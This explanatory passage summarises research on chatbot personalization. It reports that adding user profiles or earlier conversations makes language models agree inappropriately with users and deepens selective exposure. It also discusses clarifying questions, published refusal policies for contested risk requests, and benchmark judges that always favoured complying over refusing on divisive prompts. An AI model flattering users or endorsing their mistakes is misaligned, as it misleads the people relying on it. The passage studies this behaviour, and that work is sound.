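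Personalization can also make chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 language models on messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Including earlier conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different person. A profile can usefully record that someone likes short answers, but including their political views may lead the chatbot to endorse their mistakes. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that personalized chatbots also increase selective exposure, in which people mostly see information that fits their existing views.

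A chatbot can ask the user instead of guessing. In the example, a question is worth asking if the time and annoyance it causes each user amount to less than 0.6, the difference between 4.6 and 4. Asking works well when one missing fact decides which response is better, as with the tourist in San Diego. It doesn't work when users can't describe their taste in advance, and it can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because someone who wants dangerous help will ask for it.

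A developer can set a policy for questions of risk, such as refusing whenever a substantial minority considers a request unsafe. A policy makes the chatbot consistent, and publishing it lets people see and criticize the choice. The developer still has to take a side, so the disagreement remains. When the competing answers are compatible, the policy can be to give both, as with the two dates for Malaysia's independence.

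Common evaluations can penalize a developer for following such a policy. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref pairs, and it named a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8%) as in pairs where annotators agreed (73.1%). They then used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that response lost in five. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks so that a chatbot doesn't lose points for a policy that many users would prefer.
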